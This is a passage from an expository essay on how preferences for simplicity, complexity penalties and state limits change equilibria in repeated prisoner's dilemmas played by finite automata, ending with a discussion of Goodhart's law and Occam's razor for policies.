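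An opponent who knew which states were reused could take the better action in them, because either action goes unpunished there. But each player chooses at random which states to reuse, and every wrong guess sets off the long punishment phase. The opponent would need a much larger machine to find the reused states and survive the punishments along the way. If each state reduces her utility even slightly, the higher payoff doesn't justify the extra states. If she uses simplicity only to break ties, she would build the larger machine, since she accepts any number of states for a higher payoff.

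For the averages above, Hernández and Solan's conditions on the complexity penalty can hold only if each machine in the proof has at least 25 million states, so the result is better evidence about the mathematics of tie-breaks than about how people behave. Still, it undermines the idea that a tie-break is a harmless simplification of a small penalty. Hernández and Solan also give an example from another game where players who randomise reach new equilibria with only a tie-break, but they leave the full set of equilibria as an open question.

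A penalty for each state can also create equilibria that don't exist without it, which a tie-break never does. *Finite Horizon Paradoxes*, a chapter on games with a known end, considers a game of $T$ rounds that either player can stop. Both do well if they keep going, but a player could gain 2 by stopping in the last round. Counting to the last round takes $T$ states, while always continuing takes one. If the penalty is at least $2/(T-1)$ per state, it cancels the gain from counting, and continuing to the end becomes an equilibrium. For a game of 101 rounds, a penalty of 0.02 per state is enough. With a tie-break, a player would always count to get the extra 2.

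### What counts as simpler

The results so far use a measure of complexity that counts only a machine's states, not how closely it has to monitor the opponent. Banks and Sundaram (1990), in *Repeated games, finite automata, and complexity*, used a measure that also includes the amount of monitoring a strategy requires, so it can distinguish between machines with the same number of states.

Punish-first depends on monitoring. Suppose players break ties in payoff by choosing the machine with fewer states, and break any remaining ties by choosing the one that monitors less. Against punish-first, a player could use a machine that defects in round one and cooperates in every later round, whatever the opponent does. This defect-once machine has two states and earns 3, like punish-first, but it never monitors the opponent's actions. The player therefore prefers it, and the opponent can then get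 4 by always defecting.

The same argument applies to every equilibrium that Rubinstein and Abreu describe. In each, a machine doesn't repeat a state until it completes a cycle, so it could move to the next state regardless of what the opponent does. Each player would therefore stop monitoring the other. Against an opponent who never reacts, the best policy is to always defect, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium left.

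Measures that count threats as less complex have the opposite effect. Neither of Chen's measures counts threat states, such as grim trigger's D state. The table shows whether each pair of machines is an equilibrium under different tie-breaking measures.

| Measure | Two grim triggers | Two punish-firsts |
|---|---|---|
| All states | No | Yes |
| All states, then monitoring | No | No |
| States other than threat states | Yes | Yes |
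| Transitions between states other than threat states | Yes | No |

If threat states don't add to a machine's complexity, a grim trigger player gains nothing by deleting one. Punish-first fails under the last measure because each of its two states has two transitions that count, four in total. A player could add a threat state and send every unexpected action there, leaving only two transitions that count. The new machine has more states, but it is simpler by this measure and earns the same payoff.

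Each measure is a reasonable proxy for the burden of running a policy, but together they allow every combination of answers. A prediction that threats will disappear therefore depends on which burdens people notice. Oprea's results suggest that a permanent punishment is easier to run than its number of states implies, but not that it takes no effort.

### Populations of machines

In these models, a player deliberately deletes states he doesn't need. *Evolutionary Stability in Repeated Games Played by Finite Automata* is an early attempt to study the same games with evolution in place of deliberate choice. Players meet at random, and machines that do well become more common.

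In a population of grim triggers, "always cooperate" also earns 3 but has one state fewer, so even a tiny cost per state allows it to spread. Once more than about two-thirds of the population always cooperates, "always defect" averages more than 3 and spreads in turn. Without complexity costs, "always cooperate" could become that common only by chance.

The penalty on states also protects a population that always defects. Grim trigger earns 1 against always defect, the same as defectors earn against each other, and 3 against another grim trigger. Without the penalty, even a few grim triggers would do slightly better than the defectors. If each state lowers the payoff by 0.1, they do better only when they make up more than 5% of the population.

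Punish-first is harder to undermine, because always cooperate gets 0 against it. But the defect-once machine earns 3 and has the same number of states, so it can spread by chance. When it makes up more than a third of the population, always defect averages more than 3 and can take over. This is an indirect invasion, in which a new strategy that does no better than the existing population lets another succeed.

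van Veelen and García (2019), in *In and out of equilibrium II*, study these dynamics in games where players discount the future and complexity has a small, positive cost. They prove that always defect has a uniform invasion barrier, which means that any newcomer below a certain share of the population dies out, whatever its strategy. None of the more cooperative equilibria can withstand indirect invasions.

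Van Veelen and García found that cooperation can survive complexity costs. Its average level can be anywhere between zero and the level without those costs, depending on how small the costs are and how large the population is. This is plausible because the advantage of using one fewer state may be too small to matter in a population where chance has a large influence. The tie-break treats the cost as infinitely small, so it leaves out the effect of the cost's size.

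The measure of simplicity also matters. *Finite automata play repeated prisoners dilemma with information* reports simulations of a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed number of rounds. A population that began by defecting often learned to cooperate. Cooperation broke down when the simulation penalised machines for their size, but it survived when the penalty depended on how often a machine switched states. Two grim triggers never switch states while they cooperate, so neither would reduce this penalty by dropping its threat to defect.

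### Simplifying only when it is safe

Chen responded to the loss of threats by changing the definition of equilibrium and leaving complexity out of the players' preferences. A combination of policies $a^*$ is a lean equilibrium if it is a Nash equilibrium in payoffs and, for every player $i$ and every policy $a_i$ simpler than $a_i^*$,

$$(a_i,\,a_{-i}^*)\ \text{is not a Nash equilibrium},$$

where $a_{-i}^*$ stands for the other players' policies. Any player who simplifies alone therefore destroys the equilibrium.

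Two grim triggers pass this test. Any simpler strategy has one state, so a player who simplifies must either always cooperate or always defect. If he always defects, he gets 1 instead of 3, so he isn't playing a best response. If he always cooperates, the other player can gain by defecting. Neither pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, so both players keep their threats.

Lean equilibrium still removes useless complexity. Suppose each player uses a three-state version of grim trigger, with one state that cooperates and two that defect forever. Either player can delete one of the defecting states without changing what the machine does, so this pair isn't lean. Once both have done so, they have ordinary grim triggers and can't simplify further.

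Chen uses this kind of step-by-step reduction to prove that lean equilibria exist. For two machines, let $N$ be their total number of states.

- If $N=2$, each machine has one state and can't be simplified, so any Nash equilibrium is lean.
- If $N$ is larger, assume that the claim holds for all smaller totals, so that any Nash equilibrium with fewer states leads to a lean equilibrium at least as simple for each player. If our pair is already lean, we are done. If it isn't, one player can simplify and leave a Nash equilibrium with a smaller total, to which the assumption applies.

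For every Nash equilibrium, there is therefore a lean equilibrium in which no player's machine is larger. Chen's proof covers any game with a Nash equilibrium and any complexity measure that limits how many times in a row a player can simplify a given policy. A tie-break equilibrium may not exist even when a Nash equilibrium does. In the earlier version of matching pennies where one player finds heads slightly harder, the tie-break left no equilibrium even with randomising. Both players choosing each side half the time is still a lean equilibrium, because it is the game's only Nash equilibrium and so no simplification can lead to another.

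Every tie-break equilibrium is also lean. In a tie-break equilibrium, a player who switches to any simpler policy must lose payoff, since otherwise he would have preferred the switch. He could then do better by returning to his old policy, so the new combination isn't a Nash equilibrium, as the definition of a lean equilibrium requires. Two punish-first machines are therefore lean, as are two players who always defect.

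The converse is false, as grim trigger shows, and the difference in payoffs is large. Chen's results restore the deal with averages of 1.5 and 3.5. Each player uses three states, two for the cycle and one for defecting forever if the other departs from it. Player 1 could switch to a single state that always cooperates and still get 1.5, but player 2 would then defect in every round, so the simplification fails the test. Chen also shows that lean equilibria can produce any pair of average payoffs that gives each player more than 1 and mixes all three outcomes in which at least one player defects.

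Chen proves that, with the measure that counts transitions, an observer of a lean equilibrium can work out both machines from the actions alone, as long as each player's average payoff is more than 1. For example, always cooperate and grim trigger normally look identical when both players cooperate. But an observer who knows the equilibrium is lean can rule out always cooperate, because two players who never retaliate wouldn't be in equilibrium.

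### Does a player have a reason to hold back?

The observer's conclusion depends on the assumption behind it. If one grim trigger player secretly deletes his D state, the two players continue to cooperate, and neither the observer nor the other player sees anything unusual. So a player who finds the state even slightly burdensome has a reason to delete it if nobody can inspect his machine. Chen describes players in a lean equilibrium as forward-looking, but foresight gives a player no reason to keep the state if the other player won't react to its deletion.

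The situation changes if the other player may find out. Suppose that keeping the D state lowers a player's payoff by 0.01 per round. If the other player discovers that he has deleted it, she starts to defect, he eventually does the same, and his long-run average falls from 3 to 1. If the probability of discovery is $p$, deleting the state lowers his expected average by $2p$, so he should keep it if $p$ is above 0.5%. Similarly, a wholesaler who sometimes asks to see the delivery record would give the shopkeeper a good reason to maintain it. But this is an ordinary comparison of payoffs in a larger game, in which players can inspect each other's policies and respond. A model that included the inspections could explain why he keeps the record without a new definition of equilibrium.

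At the other extreme, a player who doesn't mind complexity at all has no reason to simplify, so it is unclear why he would delete a redundant state. Lean equilibrium fits better when someone other than the players does the simplifying. For example, a city council tidying up its regulations might repeal the ones that have no effect, but keep a fine that nobody has had to pay for years, because without it people would start to park in front of the fire station. The council considers how everyone would respond to a repeal, which is what the lean test checks.

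Even for a forward-looking player, the test can give the wrong answer, because it rules out any simplification that would lead another player to change policy, including a change that would benefit the player who simplified. In the following game, Row chooses a complicated or simple policy, and Column chooses left or right.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Complicated** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Simple** | 2, 2 | 3, 3 |

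Complicated and left form a Nash equilibrium, since neither player can gain by switching alone. If Row switches to simple, she still gets 2, but Column can then do better by moving to right. Simple and left therefore isn't a Nash equilibrium, so the original pair is lean and Row is supposed to keep her complicated policy. Yet if she switched to simple and Column moved to right, both would get 3.

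Chen suggests more cautious versions of the test for future work. In one, a player simplifies only if she won't lose payoff when the other players adjust to her new policy. Under that condition alone, Row can simplify in this game, but a grim trigger player still keeps his D state. Without it he would always cooperate, and an opponent who adjusted to that would defect and leave him with 0.

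## Simplicity as a limit on policies or beliefs

Under a complexity limit, a grim trigger player has no reason to delete his D state. If he can run any machine with up to two states, he gains nothing by switching to a one-state machine with the same payoff. The limit matters only when it rules out a policy that someone would otherwise choose.

In *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985), Abraham Neyman used limits on the complexity of the policies available to explain how players who strictly maximise their payoffs can cooperate.

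### Too few states to count

Suppose the prisoner's dilemma lasts for $T$ rounds, and both players know $T$. Nobody can be punished after the last round, so both players defect in it. Defecting in the second-last round therefore can't change what happens in the last, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Without a limit on complexity, the players defect in every round of every Nash equilibrium. In a ten-round game each gets 10 in total, although each would get 30 if both always cooperated.

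The argument assumes the players can keep track of the round. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) gives the simplest version of Neyman's result, in which cooperation is an equilibrium again if both players are limited to $k$ states, where $2 \le k < T$.

To see why, suppose that both players use tit for tat in the ten-round game. The only way to get more than 30 is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, which gives 31. But as long as the opponent cooperates, a machine receives the same input after every round, so if it ever returns to an earlier C state, it will cooperate forever. It therefore needs nine C states and a D state. With only nine states, a machine that defects must first do so by round nine. Tit for tat then defects in the next round, and the player gets at most 29.

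An equal limit on both players can't create an equilibrium like this in the endless game, at least if nobody randomises. The best reply to a machine never needs more states than that machine has, so any player who would gain by switching can do so within the limit. A limit can create one when the players know which round is last, because they then have a reason to count rounds, and counting takes more states than tit for tat has.

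Limiting one player can be enough to make both better off. Suppose player 1 can use at most eight states, while player 2 has no limit. Player 1 uses tit for tat, and player 2 does the same for nine rounds and then defects. Player 2 gets 31 and player 1 gets 27. Player 1 could get 29 by defecting in the last two rounds, but she would need nine states. Without the limit, each player would get only 10.

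A penalty for using memory can also outweigh the benefit of counting, as in the stopping game described earlier. In *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2008), such a penalty keeps two tit-for-tat players in equilibrium. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008) adds that penalizing one player is enough, although the other then defects in the last round. But the penalty must not apply to tit for tat's second state, or the players would drop that state, as they do in the endless game.

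Two copies of punish-first can still be an equilibrium when every state carries a penalty. Each copy gets 28 in the ten-round game. A player needs seven extra states to get 29, while always defect uses one fewer state but gets only 25. If the penalty for each player's states is subtracted once, at the end of the game, the pair is an equilibrium at any penalty from 1/7 to 3 per state.

### When the machines can count

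A limit of $T$ states or more lets a player count to the last round, so two tit-for-tat players are no longer in equilibrium. Neyman's stronger result, which he restates in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, is that near-complete cooperation is still possible. For any whole number $k$, if the game is long enough and both limits lie between $T^{1/k}$ and $T^k$, there is an equilibrium in which the players randomise and their average payoffs are within $1/k$ of full cooperation. For a thousand rounds and $k=10$, the range is from 2 to $10^{30}$ states, though the theorem's statement doesn't settle whether a thousand rounds is long enough.

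Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (1994) raised the upper bound. According to Halpern (2008), in *Computer Science and Game Theory*, they showed that it is enough for one player to have fewer than

$$2^{c_\varepsilon T}\ \text{states, where}\quad c_\varepsilon=\frac{\varepsilon}{12(1+\varepsilon)}.$$

Then, if the game is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which each player averages more than $3-\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the bound is about 190 states for 1,000 rounds, which adds nothing to the tit-for-tat result. For 2,000 rounds, it is about 36,000 states.

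They also showed that both players defect in every round of every equilibrium if each has a machine with at least $2^{T-1}$ states. A machine of that size can have a separate state for every sequence of moves the opponent might have made before each of the first $T-1$ rounds, plus one more for defecting in the last. A player can therefore follow any policy until the last round and then defect, so the backward argument applies again.

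| States allowed | What can happen in a game of $T$ rounds |
|---|---|
| 1 | Only mutual defection |
| 2 to $T-1$ | Two tit-for-tat players cooperate in every round |
| $T^{1/k}$ to $T^k$, for large $T$ | Average payoffs within $1/k$ of 3 |
| Fewer than $2^{c_\varepsilon T}$ for at least one player, for large $T$ | Average payoffs above $3-\varepsilon$ |
| At least $2^{T-1}$ for both | Only mutual defection |

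For ten rounds, tit for tat works with limits from 2 to 9, and cooperation is impossible with limits of 512 or more. These results don't show what happens with limits from 10 to 511.

It may seem odd that players who can count don't use the ability. The proof gives them something else to remember, as the course slides *Rationality and Complexity* from the University of Illinois outline:

1. In the first $d$ rounds, each player plays a randomly chosen sequence of C and D, called a business card.
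2. In the next $d$ rounds, they even out any difference in payoffs that the cards caused.
3. They then cooperate for a long stretch, after which each has to play a sequence that combines the two cards. They repeat this step for the rest of the game.
4. If either player gets anything wrong, the other defects from then on.

A machine needs different states for each of the $2^d$ possible cards it might have to remember. If $d$ is 20, there are about a million cards. Remembering the card while repeating a loop of 100 rounds then takes roughly 100 million states, and remembering it while counting through a game of 2,000 rounds takes roughly 2 billion. A player whose limit lies between these numbers can follow the routine but can't also plan a defection in the last round. The cards have to be short compared with the game, or the opening would lower the average payoff too much. But the number of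 states they use up doubles with each round added to a card, so the bound can grow exponentially with $T$.

This equilibrium is a better guide to what limits make possible than to how anyone would behave, because the players must agree on an elaborate routine whose main purpose is to waste memory. Limits also allow outcomes other than cooperation. Neyman proves that if the smaller limit keeps growing with the length of the game, but more slowly than any exponential, every pair of payoffs in the folk theorem's four-sided area becomes an approximate equilibrium outcome. Mutual defection remains one of these outcomes. *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* has a similar result for two-player games in general.

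When the players' interests are opposed, unequal limits can help the player with the larger machine. In repeated matching pennies, a player with $n$ states can choose a random sequence of $n$ heads and tails and repeat it. According to Neyman, Ben-Porath proved that an opponent gains almost nothing in the long run from a larger machine unless it is exponentially larger. With somewhat more than $2^n$ states, the opponent can test enough sequences to win nearly every round.

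A limit also rules out different policies depending on the type of machine. *Perceptron versus automaton in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2010) limits one player to a finite automaton and the other to a perceptron, a simple kind of neural network. Each type can carry out policies that the other can't. Even so, cooperation in almost every round can be an equilibrium, depending on how complex the machines are allowed to be.

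### Limits and prices

A penalty on complexity lets an agent choose a more complex policy when the extra payoff outweighs the penalty, while a limit rules out any policy that is too complex, whatever its payoff. The two can lead to different choices even when an agent acts alone. Suppose there are three policies with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 and payoffs of 0, 4 and 10. The last three columns show each policy's payoff minus a penalty for each unit of complexity.

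| Complexity | Payoff | Price of 4 | Price of 5 | Price of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −4 | −5 | −6 |
| 2 | 4 | −4 | −6 | −8 |
| 3 | 10 | −2 | −5 | −8 |

With a complexity limit of 2, the agent chooses the middle policy. No matter how large the penalty per unit of complexity is, it never leads to that choice, because the middle policy beats the simplest one only if the penalty is below 4 and the most complex one only if the penalty is above 6. On a graph of payoff against complexity, the middle policy's payoff of 4 lies below the straight line between the other two policies, which passes through 5 at a complexity of 2.

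If the agent can randomise, the result depends on whether the limit applies to average complexity or to every policy the agent uses. If average complexity must be at most 2, the agent can use the simplest policy half the time and the most complex one half the time, for an average complexity of 2 and an average payoff of 5. This beats the middle policy, which the agent therefore never uses. If every policy must have a complexity of at most 2, the most complex one is unavailable and the middle policy is best again. A limit on the average is reasonable for a budget, such as the hours an assistant works over a year, but not for a memory that can never hold more than two items.

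The even mixture is also optimal at a penalty rate of 5, but so are the two policies it mixes and every other mixture of them, since all are worth −5. Under the penalty, the agent may therefore choose the even mixture, as the limit requires, but it may equally choose any of the others.

If we multiply all the payoffs by ten, to 0, 40 and 100, an agent with a penalty of 6 per unit of complexity switches from the simplest policy to the most complex one, which is worth 82 after the penalty. An agent with a limit of 2 still chooses the middle policy. Multiplying the penalty by ten as well would leave the first agent's original choice unchanged, because that choice depends on the size of the penalty relative to the payoffs. Raising the payoffs is therefore one way to tell a penalty from a limit. A shopkeeper who finds keeping records tiresome will do it if enough money depends on it, but one who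 is unable to keep them won't.

A penalty on complexity has an advantage over separate limits when an agent has several tasks. Suppose a shopkeeper deals with two suppliers and chooses a separate policy for each. Policies with one, two and three states earn 0, 8 and 10 with the first supplier, but only 0, 1 and 1.5 with the second. If he can use at most two states for each, he earns 9 in total. With a penalty of 1.5 per state instead, he uses three states for the first supplier and one for the second. He still uses four states in total but earns 10 before the penalty. A limit of four states on the total would have the same result, because it also lets him use more states where they earn more.

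### When a price can replace a limit

Every choice that an agent makes at a price is also the best choice under some limit. Suppose policy $x^*$ maximises $u(x)-\lambda c(x)$, where $\lambda$ is zero or more. For any policy $x$ that is no more complex than $x^*$,

$$u(x)\le u(x^*)-\lambda\big(c(x^*)-c(x)\big)\le u(x^*).$$

So $x^*$ has the highest payoff among the policies whose complexity is at most $c(x^*)$. The reverse isn't always true, as the middle policy shows.

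It is true under conditions that are standard in the theory of constrained optimisation, where $\lambda$ is called a Lagrange multiplier. Suppose that the set of policies is convex, payoff is a concave function of the policy, complexity is a convex one, and at least one policy is strictly below the limit $K$. Then a policy $x^*$ is best under the limit if and only if it satisfies the limit and there is a price $\lambda\ge 0$ such that

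$$x^*\ \text{maximises}\ u(x)-\lambda c(x)\quad\text{and}\quad\lambda\big(K-c(x^*)\big)=0.$$

The last equation means that the penalty per unit of complexity must be zero if the agent doesn't use its full complexity allowance. Randomising over finitely many policies with a limit on average complexity meets these conditions if some policy is below the limit, because average utility and average complexity are both linear in the probabilities.

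The multiplier is also called a shadow price, because it measures how much the agent would gain from a slightly higher limit. In the three-policy example, raising the limit on average complexity from 2 to 2.1 raises the best average payoff from 5 to 5.5, a gain of 5 per unit of complexity. Multiplying the payoffs by ten raises the shadow price to 50. A multiplier that replaces a limit in one task can therefore be far too low or too high in another.

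### The running example under each treatment

In the endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma, three pairings of the four machines are Nash equilibria in payoffs if neither player randomises. The table shows which of them remain equilibria under each way of treating simplicity, with complexity measured by the total number of states.

| Pair | One-state limit | Two-state limit | Tie-break | Price per state | Lean equilibrium |
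|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two grim triggers | Not available | Yes | No | No, at any positive price | Yes |
| Two punish-firsts | Not available | Yes | Yes | Yes, up to 0.5 | Yes |
| Two players who always defect | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Two grim triggers survive a two-state limit because no machine can average more than 3 against either. A penalty per state gives the same result here only if it is zero, because one state already earns the highest possible payoff and a second adds nothing. Lean equilibrium also keeps the pair, but Chen assumes there that a player anticipates the opponent's response. Under a limit, a player keeps the D state only because he has no incentive to delete it, and he would do equally well without it.

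Two punish-first policies remain an equilibrium with a penalty of up to 0.5 per state, because the second state adds 0.5 to a player's payoff. Mutual defection is an equilibrium at any penalty, since it takes only one state and no other policy can get more than 1 against it. With a one-state limit, it is the only equilibrium, because players can only always cooperate or always defect, as in the single-round game. A limit that is too tight therefore prevents cooperation in the endless game, whereas in the game of known length cooperation fails if the limit is too loose.

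A limit on states removes an equilibrium if the machines it requires are too large, whether or not the players use every state. For example, the earlier deal with average payoffs of 1.5 and 3.5 takes three states per player, so a two-state limit rules it out and a three-state limit allows it. A tie-break rules it out even with no limit on states.

### Preferring simple beliefs

Simplicity can also restrict what an agent believes. Fudenberg and Mudekereza (2026), in *Complexity and Misspecification*, model an agent who worries that her model of the world is wrong. She judges each action as if an adversary had chosen the probabilities of its outcomes. If her own model gives the probabilities $q$, the adversary chooses $p$ to minimise

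$$\sum_y p(y)u(y)+\frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)+\mu H(p).$$

The second term keeps the adversary close to her model, and a higher $\rho$ means that she trusts the model less. The third term penalises entropy, so with a positive $\mu$ she worries most about simple scenarios in which a few bad outcomes are likely. Fudenberg and Mudekereza also derive the entropy penalty from a limit on how much information the agent can process. In that version, $\mu$ is the shadow price of the entropy in her worst-case beliefs.

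In Fudenberg and Mudekereza's example, a risky action pays 1 with probability 70% and otherwise 0. With $\rho=1$ and no entropy penalty, the agent judges the action as if that probability were 46%, and with $\mu=0.4$, as if it were 44%. They conclude that a preference for simplicity tends to favour safe actions, and that a strong enough preference can stop an agent from alternating between a safe action and a risky one.

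The effect on her choice is very small here. The guaranteed payoff she considers as good as the risky action falls from 0.584 to 0.582. The effect also depends on how the model describes the safe action, which has two equally likely outcomes that pay the same. This spread counts as entropy and makes the safe action look better. If one of those outcomes had a 99% probability instead, the formula would put this guaranteed payoff at about 0.85, so the same penalty would favour the risky action.

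### Trust between players with simple beliefs

When agents interact, simple beliefs can also remove a reason to cooperate. *Machine-Learning to Trust* (Spiegler, 2025) studies players who learn to predict each other by balancing a model's accuracy against its complexity, as many machine-learning systems do. The penalty for complexity affects their beliefs but is not subtracted from their payoffs.

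The game has an endless line of players. Each sees only whether the previous player cooperated, and then chooses whether to cooperate. A player loses $\theta$, a number between 0 and 1, by cooperating, and gains 1 if the next player cooperates. He therefore has a reason to cooperate only if it makes the next player more likely to cooperate.

Let $s_1$ be the probability that a player cooperates after seeing cooperation, and $s_0$ the probability after seeing defection. With accurate beliefs, a player is willing to randomise when

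$$s_1-s_0=\theta.$$

For example, if $\theta=0.6$, everyone could always cooperate after cooperation and cooperate 40% of the time after defection. Once someone has cooperated, nobody defects again, but the threat to cooperate less often makes cooperation worthwhile.

Spiegler's players may put both cases in one category and predict the same behaviour in each. Separate categories make their predictions more accurate, but each category carries a penalty of $c$. If $p$ is the long-run share of players who cooperate, merging the categories raises the average squared error of the predictions by

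$$p(1-p)(s_1-s_0)^2=p(1-p)\theta^2.$$

The players keep the categories apart only if this is at least $c$.

Full cooperation fails this test because nobody defects when $p=1$, so a separate category for what happens after a defection doesn't improve the players' predictions. The players merge the categories and come to believe that the next player will cooperate whatever they do, so each prefers to defect. In the tie-break model, a player deletes his own unused threat, whereas here he keeps a policy that punishes but no longer believes that anyone would punish him.

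Some cooperation is possible if defections are common enough to be worth predicting. With $\theta=0.6$ and $c=0.05$, at most 83% of players cooperate in the long run. At that maximum, players cooperate 93% of the time after cooperation and 33% of the time after defection. At $c=0.09$, the maximum is 50%, and at any higher $c$ there is no cooperation. In general, cooperation requires $c\le\theta^2/4$.

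This has the strange consequence that cooperation can disappear when it requires a smaller sacrifice. If $c$ stays at 0.05 and $\theta$ falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the condition fails, because $\theta^2/4$ is only 0.04. When the sacrifice is small, a small difference between $s_1$ and $s_0$ is enough to make cooperation worthwhile, but the learning method is also more likely to omit a small difference. It selects distinctions by how much they improve predictions, and one that barely improves them can still determine the best action.

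Individual players have no incentive to correct this mistake. In the equilibrium with 83% cooperation, cooperating and defecting have the same expected payoff under the true probabilities, so a player who merges the categories and defects loses nothing. But if every player does this, the average payoff falls from 0.33 to 0.

More varied circumstances make cooperation harder. Suppose that the cost $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.9, that it stays the same throughout the game, and that $c=0.15$. If only 0.8 or only 0.9 were possible, the maximum cooperation rate would be about 62% or 75%, respectively. When players need beliefs that cover both, they can cooperate at only one of the two costs, and the overall rate is at most 45%. Spiegler also proves that cooperation is generally impossible at $m$ different costs if $2cm^3>1$. This result requires players to put even situations that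 never arise in the category with the closest prediction. With $c=0.001$, they can cooperate at no more than seven costs, even if a hundred are possible.

A limit on the number of categories can have a weaker effect. With one value of $\theta$ and a limit of two categories, players can distinguish the two cases without a penalty, so full cooperation is an equilibrium again. A very small penalty also does little harm. With $\theta=0.6$ and $c=0.0001$, the maximum cooperation rate is 99.97%. By contrast, any penalty per state, however small, stops two grim triggers from being an equilibrium.

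Spiegler shows that noisy observations can produce the same rule even if players don't like simple beliefs for their own sake. Merging the categories pools the data, which reduces the error from noise but hides any real difference between the cases. If the noise in a category is inversely proportional to how often its cases occur, a player who cares only about accuracy will separate the categories when $p(1-p)(s_1-s_0)^2$ is at least $v$, a constant that measures the noise. This is the earlier condition with $v$ in place of $c$.

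Spiegler acknowledges that the noise can't fully replace the penalty. Cooperation in this game requires players to be exactly indifferent between their two actions, and beliefs based on a noisy sample would almost never make them indifferent. They would then choose the same action whatever the previous player did, and the threat that supports cooperation would disappear. The need for exact indifference comes from this particular game, in which each player sees one past action and meets each neighbour once, so it is unclear how far the numerical bounds apply to longer relationships.

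## Goodhart's law applied to payoff and to simplicity

An agent usually has only a noisy estimate of what each policy would earn, perhaps from a short trial, although we have mostly assumed that it knows. The estimate is a proxy for the payoff and can mislead the agent. A preference for simple policies can limit the damage when the agent optimises that proxy. But the number of states is itself a proxy for simplicity, and an agent that minimises it may end up with policies that only look simple.

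### The best-looking of many policies

Suppose a shopkeeper tries several ordering policies for a week each and keeps the one with the highest profit. The policies are equally good, but each week's profit includes an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. He will therefore choose the policy that had the luckiest week. The table shows how much, on average, he overestimates its profit.

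| Policies tried | Average overestimate of the winner |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ |

If $\sigma$ is $100, the best-looking of ten policies seems $154 a week better than it is, and the best-looking of 1,000 seems $324 better.

A complexity limit keeps the pool of policies small. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, 2 policies need only one state, 26 need at most two, and 1,054 need at most three. If the policies' errors were independent, raising the limit from one state to three would increase the overestimate from 0.56σ to about 3.3σ. The actual increase would be smaller, because many of these policies act alike in a trial, so their errors are not independent.

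Overestimating a policy is harmless if the others are no better, and a larger pool can even help if the policies differ in quality. Suppose their true payoffs also follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. By the reasoning in *Photons = Tokens* (2026), half of the winner's apparent advantage is then real, on average. The best-looking of ten policies seems 2.18σ better than the average policy and is 1.09σ better, while the best-looking of 1,000 seems 4.58σ better and is 2.29σ better. The shopkeeper should distrust the second estimate more but still choose from the larger pool.

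Enlarging the pool does harm if the added policies are worse or their estimates are less reliable. Suppose there are ten simple policies worth 2 each and a thousand complicated ones worth 1 each, and $\sigma=1$. The highest estimate among the simple policies is 3.54 on average, and the highest among the complicated ones is 4.24. An agent that picks the policy with the highest estimate will usually choose a complicated one and get 1 instead of 2. If 1 were subtracted from every complicated policy's estimate, the agent would choose a simple policy more often than not. Larger pools can also do harm in practice. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), selection by a learned checker gave the best true scores with about 512 candidates and far worse ones with 2,048.

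### Simplicity as a correction

Regularisation is a standard remedy for this problem in machine learning. A model's accuracy on its training data is a proxy for its accuracy on new data. This proxy is good evidence when we choose from a few models, but choosing from millions makes the best training accuracy both higher and weaker evidence. Regularisation therefore subtracts a penalty for complexity from each model's training score. The penalty represents how far we had to widen the search to include that model. This argument holds regardless of why wider searches make the proxy less reliable.

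The penalty corrects an estimate, so its size should depend on how accurate the estimate is. If the shopkeeper tries each policy for a hundred weeks instead of one, the standard deviation of the error falls to a tenth, and he needs a much smaller penalty. If he knew the payoffs exactly, he would need none. An additive penalty for complexity in his utility function would stay the same in all three cases. This is a good reason to make the correction part of how he estimates payoffs rather than part of his utility function.

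The correction also covers only part of Goodhart's law. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) repeats Manheim and Garrabrant's distinction between four variants. The regressional variant is the selection error described above. In the extremal variant, the proxy no longer tracks the target at extreme values. In the causal variant, changing the proxy doesn't change the target. In the adversarial variant, someone exploits the proxy on purpose. If a job applicant knows the employer's criteria and tailors her answers to them, having fewer applicants won't help much.

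### Is there an Occam's razor for policies?

Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest theory that fits the evidence, has a justification for beliefs that doesn't carry over to policies. Probabilities must add up to 1, so an agent with an infinite list of theories can't give them all the same positive probability. Short descriptions are also scarce, so it makes sense to reserve them for the theories the agent considers most likely. Expected payoffs have no fixed total, so if one policy turns out to be better than the agent thought, the others don't become worse. If a giant table of instructions has the highest expected payoff, a pure maximiser will use it even when simpler policies are available.

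Simplicity can still affect an agent's choice of policy indirectly. An agent that believes the world is simple will have a policy with a short description, because it can describe that world and add "do whatever is best in it". Such a policy may still be extremely hard to carry out. For example, the rules of chess fit on a page, but nobody can play perfectly. An agent that can search only a small number of policies may also start with the simple ones, since it probably wouldn't find a good complicated one. We can therefore expect simple policies from agents with simple beliefs or limited time, but this doesn't give an agent that already knows the payoffs a reason to turn down a better policy.

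The best formal case for a simplicity tie-break, *Preferring Simplicity* (Gilboa and Samuelson, 2009), is also about theories. Its agent predicts in each period whether the next observation will be 0 or 1, and gets a payoff of 1 if she is right. In the paper's example, a commuter checks whether a bus runs in six consecutive 12-hour periods and sees 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. The theory that the bus runs in every second period predicts that the pattern will continue. The theory that the observations follow the binary digits of 43/128 fits just as well, but predicts that the next six will be 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.

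There is always a perfectly fitting theory that predicts 0 next and another that predicts 1. An agent who cares only about fit has no way to choose between them, so she is right half the time. An agent who picks the simplest theory that fits has a long-run average of 1, provided the truth is on her list:

1. Only finitely many theories are at least as simple as the true one.
2. Each wrong prediction refutes the theory she was using, and she never returns to it.
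3. After a finite number of mistakes, she must therefore be using the true theory or one that makes the same predictions.

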